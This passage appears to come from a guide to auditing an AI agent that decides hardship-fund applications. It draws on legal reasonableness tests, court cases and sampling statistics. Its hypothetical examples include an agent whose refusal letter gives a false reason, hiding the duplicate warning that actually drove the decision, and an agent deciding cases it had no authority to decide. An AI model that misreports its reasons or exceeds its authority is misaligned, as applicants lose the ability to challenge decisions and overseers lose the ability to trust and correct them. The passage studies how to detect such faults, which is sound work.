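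### Checking a letter against the rules

A computer can check one part of an explanation, its fit with the law, without knowing anything about the model. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) tested this on explanations in benefit notices, using CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, and 50 published appeal decisions.

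In their system, a language model translates the eligibility regulations into logical rules, each linked to its source. Under one rule, a household is ineligible if its gross income exceeds the limit for its size. The model then translates the notice in the same way, and the researchers add the facts of the case. A *solver*, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together, looks for contradictions and identifies the regulations involved in any it finds.

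In one case, a county had stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. His income was $2,678.41 a month and the limit was $2,082, so the solver found the explanation consistent with the law. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the same explanation, the solver reported a contradiction, because too much income cannot be a reason to approve someone.

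They did this for all 50 cases, producing 100 versions to test. The system classified about 98% correctly, and all the errors were in cases about student status. It was less precise about which regulation was at fault. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards naming the right regulations and penalises naming wrong ones, it scored from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

These results show that the translation works, but not that the system would catch many real mistakes. An official would also notice a letter saying that someone qualifies because they earn too much. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla did not test faults that are more likely in real notices, such as using an outdated limit or overlooking an exemption. They also acknowledge that logical rules cannot fully capture discretionary standards. For the hardship fund, a solver could reject a letter that refuses someone for living outside the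 city when the council tax record shows that they live inside it, but it could not determine whether a broken cooker is "exceptional hardship".

The man's own case also shows that an explanation can be consistent with the law and still give the person nothing to respond to. He did not dispute the amounts, but he testified that someone had told him his unemployment benefit would not count as income. The quoted explanation passed the solver's check but did not mention that the county had counted the benefit, which was the one thing he wanted to challenge.

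A stated reason can also be consistent with the law but untrue. If the hardship agent refuses someone because of their religion and the letter gives their savings as the reason, the solver will only check whether savings can justify a refusal.

### Comparing the letter, the log and the agent's behaviour

To check whether the reason given in the letter is true, the auditor can compare it with what the agent wrote while it worked and with what the agent does when that reason no longer applies.

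Suppose the father's letter says that the agent refused him because his bank statements were incomplete. The agent's logged reasoning mentions the statement that failed to open, but it also says that the application is "probably a repeat". The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. **List the reasons.** The letter gives one. The log adds the duplicate warning, and the team leader's note about spending is a third possibility.
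2. **Repeat the original decision.** The auditor runs the unchanged file 20 times through a test copy of the agent, because a single run could differ by chance.
3. **Remove the stated reason.** The third bank statement now opens and shows nothing unusual. Everything else stays the same.
4. **Remove the other possible reasons.** The auditor does this one at a time, and then in combination with the stated reason.

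| Version of the father's file | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 |
| Third bank statement opens | 17 |
| Team leader's note removed | 16 |
| Duplicate warning removed | 4 |
| Duplicate warning removed and third bank statement opens | 3 |

The missing bank statement made almost no difference, so sending it to the city would probably not have helped the father. The agent still refused in 17 runs when it could read the statement, but in only four when the statement was missing and the warning was removed. The warning was therefore the main reason for the refusal, and the letter did not mention it.

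The auditor needs both kinds of run because a decision can have more than one sufficient reason. Suppose another applicant lives outside the city and also has £20,000 in savings. Both are true reasons for refusing her, but the agent will still refuse her if the auditor changes only her address or only her savings, and will stop only when both change. An auditor who stopped after removing the stated reason would wrongly conclude that the letter was false.

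Twenty runs are enough to distinguish 18 refusals from four, but not from 16, so the team leader's note might have a small effect that this test cannot detect. To measure it, the auditor would have to test the note on many applications, as with the complaints about missed bins.

The log also helps to locate the fault. Here the agent's reasoning mentioned the warning, so the problem may lie in the letter template, which might include "incomplete documents" as an option but have no wording for a suspected duplicate. The city could fix that in an afternoon. If the log had also given the bank statement as the reason, the agent's explanation would have been misleading, and nobody could have discovered this by reading the log. The city would then have to doubt the agent's explanations in other cases.

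The test requires the same version of the model, the same instructions and the original documents. If the supplier has withdrawn that version, rerunning the case on its replacement gives only indirect evidence of why the old one refused the father. The city should therefore test a sample of letters every month, while the version that wrote them is still running.

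## Was the result within the range of reasonable decisions?

An agent can stay within its authority, weigh the right factors, hear the applicant, give its true reasons and still reach an absurd result. In *reasonableness review*, the auditor checks whether a decision falls within the range open to a reasonable decision-maker. Proportionality is a stricter test, in which the auditor weighs a measure's aim against the harm it does. A refusal can pass one version of these tests and fail another, so the auditor should choose a version before looking at the result.

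### Four versions of the test

The English version is named after a 1947 case in which a cinema company unsuccessfully challenged Wednesbury council's ban on children at Sunday films. Under the first part of the *Wednesbury* test, a court sets a decision aside only if it is "so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could ever have come to it". In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), known as *Johnson*, the Court of Appeal also quoted a simpler wording, under which the question is whether the decision is outside the range of reasonable ones. Under the second part, a decision can fail if no evidence supported an important step in the reasoning, or if the reasoning involved a serious logical error.

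The US test, whether a decision is "arbitrary and capricious", puts more weight on the reasoning. In *State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a federal agency's decision to scrap a rule that required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency thought that many people would detach the belts, but it never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court held that the agency had not given an adequate basis and explanation for its decision. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice (Pierce, 2026). *State Farm* lists four faults, and only the last concerns the result by itself. The hardship agent could rely on a forbidden factor, such as a past complaint about the council; ignore an important issue, such as rent arrears; give an explanation that contradicts the evidence, such as a high income when the payslips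 show none; or reach an implausible result, such as finding no hardship in a family that cannot buy food.

Canadian judges start with the decision-maker's reasons. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to undercover Russian spies, and an official cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception for the children of foreign diplomats and officials. In 2019, the Supreme Court of Canada found the cancellation unreasonable because the official had not dealt with strong arguments that the exception applied only to children whose parents had diplomatic immunity. Caselaw Ninja's *Reasonableness Review* reproduces the court's explanation that this kind of review covers both the reasoning and the outcome. Daly's *One Year of Vavilov* describes two types of fundamental flaw: reasoning with no rational chain of analysis, and a decision that the facts or the law cannot support.

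Administrative Law Matters' *The Vavilov Framework II* points out that under *Vavilov*, a court may not replace a bad explanation with a better one of its own. Two of the nine judges rejected this rule. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's summary, they thought the majority's approach gave judges too much room to replace experts' decisions. *Vavilov* was still the default approach in Canada in July 2025, according to *Don't Just Do It—justify It!* (2025), a note by the law firm Torys.

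Proportionality applies mainly where a decision interferes with a right. The Hague District Court (2020) used it to review a Dutch system for detecting fraud, and its questions can be put in this order:

1. Does the measure have a legitimate aim?
2. Is the need serious enough to justify interfering with the right?
3. Could the decision-maker achieve the aim in a less harmful way?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the aim and the harm?

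A sensible, well-explained decision can still fail the last two questions. These questions also require the most judgement from the reviewer, so they bring the reviewer closest to making the decision again.

### One refusal, four answers

Suppose a woman with asthma applies to the hardship fund in January because her boiler has broken. The repair costs £420. She has £700 in savings, but £650 of that must go on rent this Friday. Her next wages would cover the repair but will not arrive for nine days. The agent refuses, and the only reason in its letter is that her savings would pay for the repair.

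Suppose the agent had instead written a fuller letter, accepting that the rent would use up her savings, pointing out that she could pay for the repair in nine days, and adding that it had "noted" her asthma.

| Version | Original letter | Fuller letter |
|---|---|---|
| *Wednesbury*, result only | Probably passes. Some sensible officials would refuse a person who can pay in nine days. | Probably passes, for the same reason. |
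| *State Farm* | Fails. The agent ignored the rent, which takes nearly all her savings. | Probably passes. It covers the important points and fits the evidence. |
| *Vavilov* | Fails. The auditor cannot rescue the refusal by pointing to her wages, because the agent did not rely on them. | Doubtful. Noting her asthma does not explain why she can manage nine days without heating. |
| Proportionality | Fails. A £60 grant for an electric heater would have protected most of the money and most of her health. | Fails, for the same reason. |

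The differences are smaller in practice than in the table. An English court would probably fault the original letter under the second part of *Wednesbury*, and US courts also refuse to supply reasons that an agency did not give. A court might not apply proportionality, because refusing a discretionary grant does not usually interfere with a right.

The versions also lead to different corrections. If the refusal fails *State Farm* or *Vavilov*, the city should decide again and explain its decision properly, and it may lawfully refuse her again. If the refusal fails proportionality because of the heater, the city has to change the result, because a better explanation would not fix the problem.

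### The benefit that depended on payday

Courts rarely find a decision irrational, but one did so in *Johnson*, which involved an automated calculation of universal credit, a British benefit that tops up low wages. In 2018, a single parent who received help with housing costs could earn £192 a month (the work allowance) before the benefit fell. Above that, it fell by 63p for every extra pound earned. The computer counted wages in the monthly period in which they arrived, and each period started on the day of the month when the person had first claimed.

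Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, claimed on 31 August 2017, so her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. Her employer paid her £472 on the last working day of each month. When a month ended on a weekend or bank holiday, her employer paid her early, and the payment fell in the previous period. The table shows the deductions for early 2018, calculated from those figures.

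| Period | Paydays in the period | Deduction from her benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 27 February | 31 January | (472 − 192) × 0.63 = £176.40 |
| 28 February to 30 March | 28 February and 29 March | (944 − 192) × 0.63 = £473.76 |
| 31 March to 29 April | None | £0 |
| 30 April to 30 May | 30 April | (472 − 192) × 0.63 = £176.40 |

The two middle deductions came to £473.76, but would have been £352.80 with one payday in each period. The difference of £120.96 is 63% of one £192 allowance, which she could not use in a month with no wages. This happened four times in 2018, so she lost about £484 over the year.

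The payments also varied widely from month to month. Claire Woods, another of the four claimants, received more than £1,000 in some months and £64 in another. She wanted to become an occupational therapist, but she took a secretarial job at a livestock auction because the National Health Service paid its staff on the last working day of the month. Yet the government had designed universal credit to encourage people to work and get on.

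The women had won in the High Court, which read the regulations as allowing an adjustment. The Court of Appeal disagreed with that reading and accepted that an automated system needs clear rules. Although the computer had calculated correctly under the regulations, the court ruled for the women because it was irrational for the minister to refuse to add an exception for this problem.

The department argued that any system with firm rules produces hard cases, that rebuilding the calculator would cost at least £7.35 million, and that correcting a case by hand would take an hour and a half. The judges were not persuaded. It is predictable which months will end on a weekend, and the regulations already contained other exceptions. The problem affected many thousands of people, possibly 85,000, who could not realistically change their payday or their assessment period. No document showed that officials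 had ever raised the problem with the minister. Lord Justice Underhill stressed that even very harsh results in some individual cases would not have been enough to make the decision unreasonable.

The court left the department to choose a solution. Three days later, a minister told Parliament that the department would not appeal, according to the House of Commons' *Universal Credit* (2020).

An auditor can look for similar faults by changing details that should not matter. If the hardship agent adds up an applicant's deposits over the past 30 days, someone paid on 28 February and 29 March will seem to earn twice their real wage if they apply on certain days. The auditor should run the same application with several dates and see whether the decision changes.

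### A fraud detector that nobody could check

The people who challenged the Dutch system SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) could not demonstrate a fault the way Johnson's lawyers did with a calendar, because the government kept the model secret. SyRI combined up to 17 broad categories of data from different public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Each warning sign added points, and people who scored above a threshold could become the subject of a risk report. The authorities could keep a report for two years without telling the person.

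The Hague District Court reviewed the law behind SyRI against the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. It also accepted that the need was serious, because undisputed government estimates put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at €500 million to €1 billion. The claimants argued that SyRI's projects had produced no results, but the court did not require the government to prove in advance that the system worked.

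SyRI failed the fair balance test. The government disclosed neither the warning signs nor how it had validated them, so the court could not tell whether the model was sound. The authorities had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods they considered problem areas. The court saw a risk that the system would link fraud with poverty or an immigrant background, and could not check whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. Staff removed some false alarms, but nobody outside could see how they made the final selection. No independent body reviewed a project beforehand to check whether it needed so much data.

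The judges held that without a way to check the model, or other safeguards to make up for the secrecy, the law did not ensure that the intrusion was always proportionate. They did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone or that its scores were wrong. Privacy First, one of the organisations behind the case, reports that the government did not appeal.

The hardship fund's duplicate detector intrudes much less, but the contractor also withholds the data behind the detector's warnings. Under *Wednesbury*, an auditor who could not examine the detector would have little basis for calling its use unreasonable. Under proportionality, the city has to justify the intrusion, so the contractor's secrecy counts against the city.

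### Choosing a version

Reviewers usually become stricter as the stakes rise. English judges more closely examine decisions that threaten fundamental rights. LexisNexis Canada's account of *Vavilov* lists the potential impact on the individual among the things that limit what a decision-maker can reasonably do.

In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude propose three reasons for US courts to be stricter when an agency has used AI to make policy: the statute leaves many value judgements open, the AI did substantive work such as drafting the policy, or the subject affects people's rights or safety. The first reason departs from usual practice, since courts generally give an agency more latitude when its mandate is broad. They argue that Congress left those judgements to people, and that AI has no experience or morals to draw on. They offer the three reasons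 as a starting point for discussion.

All three factors favour a strict audit of the hardship agent. "Exceptional hardship" is a broad standard, the agent makes the whole decision, and a refusal can leave someone without heating. But they do not tell the auditor which test to use. A workable rule is to take the first of these that fits:

1. If the decision intrudes on a right or takes away something a person already has, use proportionality. The duplicate detector's searches through residents' records belong here.
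2. If it refuses or penalises a particular person, use *Vavilov*. This covers the hardship refusals.
3. If it sets a rule or threshold for many cases, use *State Farm*. An example is the £1,000 savings limit in the agent's instructions.
4. Otherwise, use *Wednesbury*, which the judges in *Braganza* adapted for a private employer. It suits an assistant that books a hotel for its user.

This rule is a suggestion for auditors, and no court has adopted it. Its main advantage is that the agent has to give detailed reasons only where somebody else has a stake in them. A user who asks for a hotel under £120, for example, does not need a detailed explanation of the alternatives.

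### Measuring how an agent uses its latitude

None of these tests shows how an agent uses the discretion a vague policy gives it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure this. The researchers studied the people and models that judge which of two chatbot answers is better, because developers use those judgements to train AI systems. These judges have considerable discretion because principles like "be helpful" and "avoid harm" can favour different answers.

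The researchers took 21 principles and had GPT-4o decide, for each pair of answers, which one each principle favoured, if either. They sorted the pairs into three groups:

- *Consensus:* at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, so there is no room for discretion.
- *Conflict:* at least two principles favour different answers, so the judge has to rank them.
- *Indifference:* no principle favours either answer, so the principles give no guidance.

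They then calculated two main figures. *Arbitrariness* is the share of consensus pairs in which the judge chose the answer the principles opposed. *Supremacy* is how often the judge sided with one principle when it conflicted with another. Both exclude pairs on which the judge had no preference.

Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs. Human judges went against a consensus in 28.9% of cases in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic and in 14.4% in one from Peking University. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3% and 6.9% of cases, respectively. GPT-4o's rate was under 1% on both, but that result means little because GPT-4o had also decided what the consensus was.

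"Arbitrary" may be too harsh a word for the human results. Neither dataset came with a complete list of principles, so the researchers measured people against a list they had not been following. Some disagreements may have arisen because the list was incomplete or GPT-4o misapplied it. The models are also old now.

The method is still useful for an audit, where the agent does have a policy to follow. The city could take 200 pairs of past applications and have officials decide which application each aim of the policy favours. Suppose the aims agree in 90 pairs, and the agent goes against them in nine, or 10%. The auditor should read those nine. In another 60 pairs, one application meets a greater need and the other makes the money go further. If the agent chooses the more economical application in 42 of them (70%) and experienced officials do so in 18 (30%), the agent gives much more weight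 to saving money than the city's own staff do. Each of those choices might be reasonable by itself, but the city would probably want to know about the pattern.

### Simulating the reasonable person

Reviewers often have to guess what a reasonable person would do, and critics suspect that reviewers describe themselves instead. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) tried to replace some of this guesswork with data by using language models to repeat three published studies of ordinary people's judgements about negligence, consent and the meaning of contracts. The models made about 10,000 simulated decisions.

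A model trained on legal textbooks might recite the law instead of reasoning like a member of the public. It might also adjust its answers if given two versions of a scenario together. Arbel therefore used scenarios that were unlikely to appear in the training data and gave each one to a fresh session with no memory of the others. Arbel assigned the versions at random, as if the sessions were participants in an experiment.

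The models reproduced some patterns that differ from what law students learn. When judging negligence, for instance, they gave more weight to whether the person had done what others usually do than to costs and benefits. They also rated hidden fees more enforceable than fair, as ordinary consumers do.

Arbel found that the models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters. They exaggerated some effects and understated others. Arbel recommends using the method as a reference, like a dictionary, and leaving the decision to a person.

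This limit is serious for the hardship fund, because almost everyone would agree that savings and illness both matter, and the difficult question is how much. The studies also concerned members of the public, whereas the *Wednesbury* test concerns what a reasonable public authority could do. An official who knows the fund's budget may reasonably refuse someone whom most people would help. The auditor could use 200 simulated judgements to find refusals that look odd, then send those to a panel of experienced officials. But the simulated judgements might share a mistake with the hardship agent and so fail to reveal it, especially if both come from the same model.

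### Passing the test while doing the job badly

The main objection to reasonableness as an audit criterion is that judges designed it to tolerate poor decisions, and a city would not keep an employee whose work only met that standard. Bolinder (2026) writes that US courts should not intervene even if an agency's action "seems unwise", as long as the agency has explained it and connected it rationally to the statute's purpose.

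The problem gets worse when an agent makes many decisions. Suppose ten officials separately decide the same 100 borderline applications, and each approves between 45 and 70 of them. The agent approves 12. At least one official also refused each of the 88 applications the agent refused, so an auditor who checked the refusals one at a time might pass them all, even though the agent refused far more applications than any official did.

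One reply is that the legal tests only set a floor, and that the city should also measure how good the agent's decisions are. This is mostly convincing, because the two kinds of test find different faults. An accuracy test that compared universal credit payments with the regulations would have found nothing wrong with Johnson's payments. Even if the testers had counted all 85,000 affected claimants as errors, the error rate would have been only about 1.3% across the 6.5 million households the department expected to cover. The fault would still have taken hundreds of pounds a year from people who could do nothing about it.

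The reply is weaker where there is no correct answer to measure against, such as whether a broken boiler is an exceptional hardship. In such cases, the auditor can check whether the agent's overall pattern of decisions is within a reasonable range. If ten officials each approve between 45 and 70 applications and the agent approves 12, its pattern is outside the range, even though each refusal is reasonable on its own. The officials may share a bias, so the city should choose people with different experience and look at where they disagree.

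### Deference to an agent that can be retrained

A more basic argument against giving an agent any latitude is that a city can quickly rewrite its agent's instructions if it dislikes the decisions, and the developer can retrain the model. Courts, by contrast, cannot change how an official thinks, and they defer to officials because of their mandate and expertise. On this argument, the city has no reason to accept a decision it disagrees with just because a reasonable agent could have made it.

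The city does not have to show that an AI agent's decisions were unreasonable before changing them, because the agent has no democratic mandate and no career to protect. If the agent has refused to pay for some broken boilers and the city would rather pay for all of them, it can tell the agent to do so even if the refusals were reasonable.

The city chose the policy, so an auditor who marks every disagreement as a fault replaces the city's policy with a personal one. Reviewers also disagree with one another. If two of them would decide 20 of 100 borderline applications differently, an agent trained to match the first will get 20 "wrong" according to the second.

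Retraining may also work less well than the argument assumes. Buyl and colleagues ranked their principles by how strongly each judge favoured them, then counted how many pairs of principles a model put in the opposite order from people. One small model, Llama-3 8B, reversed 69.0% of the pairs on Anthropic's dataset before training on human preferences and 71.2% afterwards. Larger and newer models may learn better, but the city should test whether a retrained agent has picked up its officials' judgement.

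Latitude is therefore best understood as a limit on the auditor, and the city can narrow that latitude at any time. If the city decides in March that nobody with asthma should go without heating in winter, it should write that into the policy. The auditor can then treat a refusal in April as a breach of the policy, but should judge the January refusal by the policy the agent had at the time.

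## From individual findings to an audit result

The audit of the father's refusal has found several faults, including the missing referral and the misleading letter. The city has to decide which of these faults require a new decision. It also needs to know how common the faults are among the thousands of cases that nobody has examined.

### How much a fault has to matter

An English rule in force since April 2015 bars a remedy when a fault is highly likely to have made no substantial difference. The *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* added it to the Senior Courts Act as section 31(2A). A public body can raise the point at the start, and if the judge agrees, the case normally goes no further.

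The Court of Appeal has discouraged judges from guessing what an official would have done, though the rule seems to invite it. UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different?* (2026) describes how Hippolyte, a woman from St Lucia, applied to stay in the UK under the Windrush Scheme, which covers Commonwealth citizens who settled there before 1973, and their children. She met every condition except continuous residence, which she failed because she had often travelled back to St Lucia. The Home Secretary refused her without considering whether to make an exception, and so fettered the discretion to make one. The first judge accepted this but refused a remedy, reasoning that the Home Secretary would very probably have turned her down anyway.

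In 2025 the Court of Appeal overturned that conclusion because there was no evidence of what the Home Secretary would have done. The government offered a witness statement on appeal, but the court refused it as too late. According to Administrative Court Blog's *First appellate reversal of “no substantial difference” finding* (2025), this appears to be the first time an appeal court has reversed such a finding, and courts accept the “no substantial difference” argument less readily for some legal errors than for others.

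Australian law is more favourable to the challenger. The High Court of Australia's *LPDT v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2024) concerned a Vietnamese man who lost his visa after several drug convictions. A tribunal that refused to restore the visa misapplied three of the factors that a ministerial direction required it to weigh. One was reoffending after an official warning, and an appeal court found "not a skerrick of evidence" that it applied. The appeal court nevertheless thought the errors had made no difference.

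The High Court unanimously disagreed. It held that a fault is normally material if the decision *could* realistically have been different without it, and that the challenger need not show that it *would* have been. The errors had contributed to the tribunal's weighing, and nothing showed that the result would inevitably have been the same. The court's summary adds that judges should not speculate about how the tribunal would have weighed the factors if it had done so correctly (High Court of Australia). The judges had disagreed about materiality for years, as Administrative Law Matters' *New Material* explains, and wrote this judgment to settle the matter.

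The American position is less settled, because the rule of "prejudicial error" in section 706 fits poorly with the older *Chenery* case, under which courts normally send a faulty decision back to the agency. The two rules conflicted in a dispute about e-cigarettes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had said that it would consider manufacturers' plans for keeping their products away from minors, but then refused applications without reading the plans in them. It called this error harmless because it had found every plan it had read inadequate.

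SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025) records a unanimous Supreme Court ruling that the lower court had used the wrong standard to reject the FDA's argument that its error was harmless. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the error was harmless. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) explains that a court may not need to send a decision back to the agency if the error had no bearing on the decision's procedure or substance. Showing that the agency would have reached the same result is not always enough to avoid sending it back.

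Notice & Comment's *A Small Step to a Better APA* argues for excusing more errors because agencies would still fear judicial review and would not become much more careless. This argument is weaker for a contractor that adjusts its agent to whatever the audit penalises. But an auditor, unlike most courts, can leave a decision in place and still require the contractor to fix the fault behind it.

### Running the decision again without the fault

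AUSPUBLAW's *What If?* describes materiality as the counterfactual question of what would have happened without the error. An official cannot answer it reliably, because they now know about the complaint and cannot forget the first decision. A fresh copy of an AI agent has no memory of that decision, so the auditor can remove the fault, rerun the case and let the agent exercise its own discretion. This could supply the kind of evidence that the Court of Appeal found missing in Hippolyte's case.

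In the father's case, removing the duplicate warning cut refusals from 18 in 20 runs to four, so the warning was material under both the English and Australian tests.

The English and Australian tests would disagree on other results. Suppose the agent refuses another applicant in all 100 runs of the original file, and in 85 of 100 runs with the fault removed. An English judge might find it highly likely that the outcome would have been the same, while an Australian judge would probably treat 15 grants in 100 as a realistic possibility of a different outcome. Courts do not attach percentages to these phrases, so the auditor has to choose a threshold beforehand. For the hardship fund, the Australian test makes more sense, because a fresh decision costs the city little and a wrongful refusal can leave a family without a cooker.

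Randomness makes reruns harder to interpret. When the father's third bank statement opened, the agent granted his application in three of 20 runs, but it also did so in two of 20 runs when nothing had changed. The auditor should therefore ask whether removing the fault raises the chance of a grant, not only whether a different outcome was a realistic possibility, because an agent that varies enough could have decided almost any case differently.

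Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured this variation in 20 set-ups (models with particular settings) by repeatedly giving each one the facts of difficult legal disputes, without any arguments. The set-ups gave their most common answer in 71% to 97% of runs. Answers in routine hardship cases should vary less, but the auditor still needs several runs of each version.

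**Model updates** can make a faithful rerun impossible. One supplier withdrew a model used in that study before a follow-up experiment. The researchers ran the follow-up on its successor and reran the original prompts there too, so that both sets of results came from the same model. An auditor could do the same, though this would give only indirect evidence about the old model.

**Unrecorded context** is a problem even if the model is still available. The agent may have searched a database that has since changed, or read an instruction that the contractor did not save. If the unchanged file no longer produces the original result in most runs, the record may be incomplete or the original result may have been a fluke. The auditor should not draw conclusions from reruns with the fault removed until the difference is explained.

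Some faults also leave information out of the file, so the auditor cannot correct them by deleting text. The city never asked the father about the duplicate warning, so his file contains no answer. The auditor can ask him now and add his reply about his brother. If he cannot be found, the auditor can try a few plausible replies. The High Court of Australia made a similar allowance for people who had no chance to respond, because a court can often infer that they might have offered something useful.

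The missing referral is harder to test because an official should have considered the case, and rerunning the agent cannot show what that official would have done. The auditor could give the file to several officials who do not know the original result. If they all refuse, the same outcome was likely, but the father still has not had a decision from someone with the power to refuse him.

### Faults that count even if the outcome would not change

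Under the High Court's reasoning in *LPDT*, bias or a reasonable appearance of bias invalidates a decision whether or not it affected the decision. A result so unreasonable that it exceeds the decision-maker's power also invalidates the decision, but the reason is that a fault in the result necessarily affects the decision.

An auditor should go further than this and count four kinds of fault without asking for a changed outcome:

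- **No authority.** The principal reserved the decision for someone else or withheld the power altogether. The auditor cannot approve the result on the principal's behalf, however sensible it is.
- **Bias.** If the contractor earns more when the agent refuses people, applicants have good reason to distrust even the correct refusals.
- **A forbidden factor.** If the agent's reasoning holds someone's religion against them, the same reasoning may decide the next case, even if this applicant had too much money to qualify.
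- **False reasons or a missing record.** The applicant cannot challenge the real reason, and the auditor may be unable to tell whether any other fault was material.

Not all of the last three require a new decision. A false reason may require only a corrected letter and a new deadline for complaints. An English court might refuse a remedy for any of the four under section 31(2A), but the city can ask its auditor to report them anyway.

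### From 400 cases to 10,000

Suppose the agent has made 10,000 decisions. The auditor draws 400 at random, instead of relying on complaints, and human reviewers find a fault in 12 of them (3.0%).

Another sample of 400 would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval suits rare faults better than the usual "plus or minus" formula. With *p* as the rate in the sample, *n* as its size and *z* = 1.96:

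- centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
- half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 faults in 400, the centre is 3.4% and the half-width is 1.7 points. The interval runs from 1.7% to 5.2%, or roughly 170 to 520 faulty decisions among the 10,000.

The auditor then reruns the 12 cases with the faults removed, and the usual outcome changes in five. That is 1.25% of the sample, with an interval of 0.54% to 2.89%. If each decision concerns a different person, roughly 54 to 289 people received a different outcome because of a fault. The wide range is a reason to examine more cases before setting aside money for compensation.

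The table breaks down the 12 faults. Officials decided the two cases with missing referrals afresh because rerunning the agent would not have answered the question.

| Fault | Cases | Outcome changes | What the city should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused a case affecting a child without a referral | 2 | 0 | Set the refusals aside and have an official issue valid decisions |
| Did not tell the applicant about a duplicate warning | 3 | 3 | Hear the applicants and decide again |
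| Decided without a necessary document | 3 | 2 | Decide the two affected cases again and record the third |
| Gave the wrong reason in the letter | 4 | 0 | Send corrected letters |

Seven cases therefore need a new decision. In five the outcome changed, and the other two are the refusals the agent had no authority to make.

When a computer can check a limit, the city should check every decision instead of relying on a sample. A sample of 400 could easily miss the only £5,000 payment in 10,000 decisions, but a search of the payment records would find it in seconds.

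### Correcting the count from a model reviewer

A language model can read all 10,000 logs, but its count of faults may be badly wrong. As a separate example, suppose a model reviewer catches 80% of faulty decisions and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. It flags 300 decisions, or 3%. To estimate the true rate, the auditor subtracts the false alarms and allows for the missed faults:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate) = (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 1.3%

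| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 103 | 197 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 9,675 | 9,700 |
| Total | 128 | 9,872 | 10,000 |

Nearly two-thirds of the flags are false alarms. The audit flags only 2% of sound decisions, but there are about 77 of those for every faulty one.

The correction is also sensitive to small errors in the reviewer's false-alarm rate. If the reviewer flags 1% of sound decisions, the true fault rate is 2.5%, but if it flags 3% of them, there may be no faults. Testing the reviewer on 400 decisions known to be sound would not measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough. Eight false alarms would give an estimate of 2%, with a Wilson interval from 1.0% to 3.9%.

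Having people read every flagged case and a random sample of the rest is safer. Suppose they read 700 files, confirming 103 of the 300 flags and finding one fault among 400 unflagged decisions. The reviewer then probably missed between 4 and 136 faults in the unflagged group, so the total number of faults is probably between 107 and 239.

### Why an average score misleads

Averaging a decision's results across ten tests can give a high score to a decision that a court could set aside completely. Suppose the hardship agent reads every document, hears the applicant and explains itself clearly, but pays £5,000 without the authority to do so. It fails only the authority test and scores 90%. A second agent grants £300 within its powers but skips one document and writes a confusing letter, so it scores 80%. The average ranks the £5,000 payment higher, even though the High Court of Australia describes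 a decision with this kind of fault as legally "no decision at all".

The auditor should therefore report authority separately, as a pass or a fail, and do the same for the other faults that count regardless of the outcome. If the city wants a single number to compare two versions of its agent, it can use the share of decisions that someone has to make again. In the sample, that share was seven in 400, or 1.75%, with an interval of about 0.9% to 3.6%.

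### Whether human judges agree

These figures depend on a competent reviewer being able to recognise a fault. Judges often disagree about whether a decision is faulty even when they agree on the test, as in *Braganza*, where the Supreme Court split three to two. Court statistics would be a poor way to estimate an agent's fault rate, because people bring only some disputes to court and, as *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) points out, most cases end without a published opinion.

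They instead used an experiment in which earlier researchers had given 31 US federal judges and 91 law students the same appeal from a war crimes conviction. The researchers varied whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. One version of the defendant regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, while the other mocked the tribunal. The legal question was what kind of help to an army makes someone responsible for its crimes, so his later conduct should have had little or no bearing on it.

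Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o each of the four versions of the case 25 times. The results differed most clearly when the earlier ruling supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, compared with about 91% of the time for the students and only about 40% for the judges. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their reasons. In three of the 31 decisions, the judge's written reasoning supported the opposite result, though the judges had only an hour.

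An auditor should therefore test both the agent and the human reviewers for the influence of forbidden factors. A reviewer who feels sorry for an applicant may find a legal fault in a refusal without realising that sympathy led them to it.

It is less clear that models make better reviewers. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge, because it decided like a student and could not depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. In an audit, strict rule-following helps when checking the £500 limit but hinders when judging whether hardship is exceptional.

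Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with other models and settings, and 12 of the 14 repeats gave results closer to the students' than to the judges'. Sympathy had an effect in four of the eight repeats in which the model received the full documents, and in one of those four the model was harsher on the sympathetic defendant. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to assess the conviction as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, its answers began to vary with sympathy. Because the wording of the task can change the answers, the auditor should set the reviewer's instructions before the audit and test any change to them.

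### Reviewers that the last argument can sway

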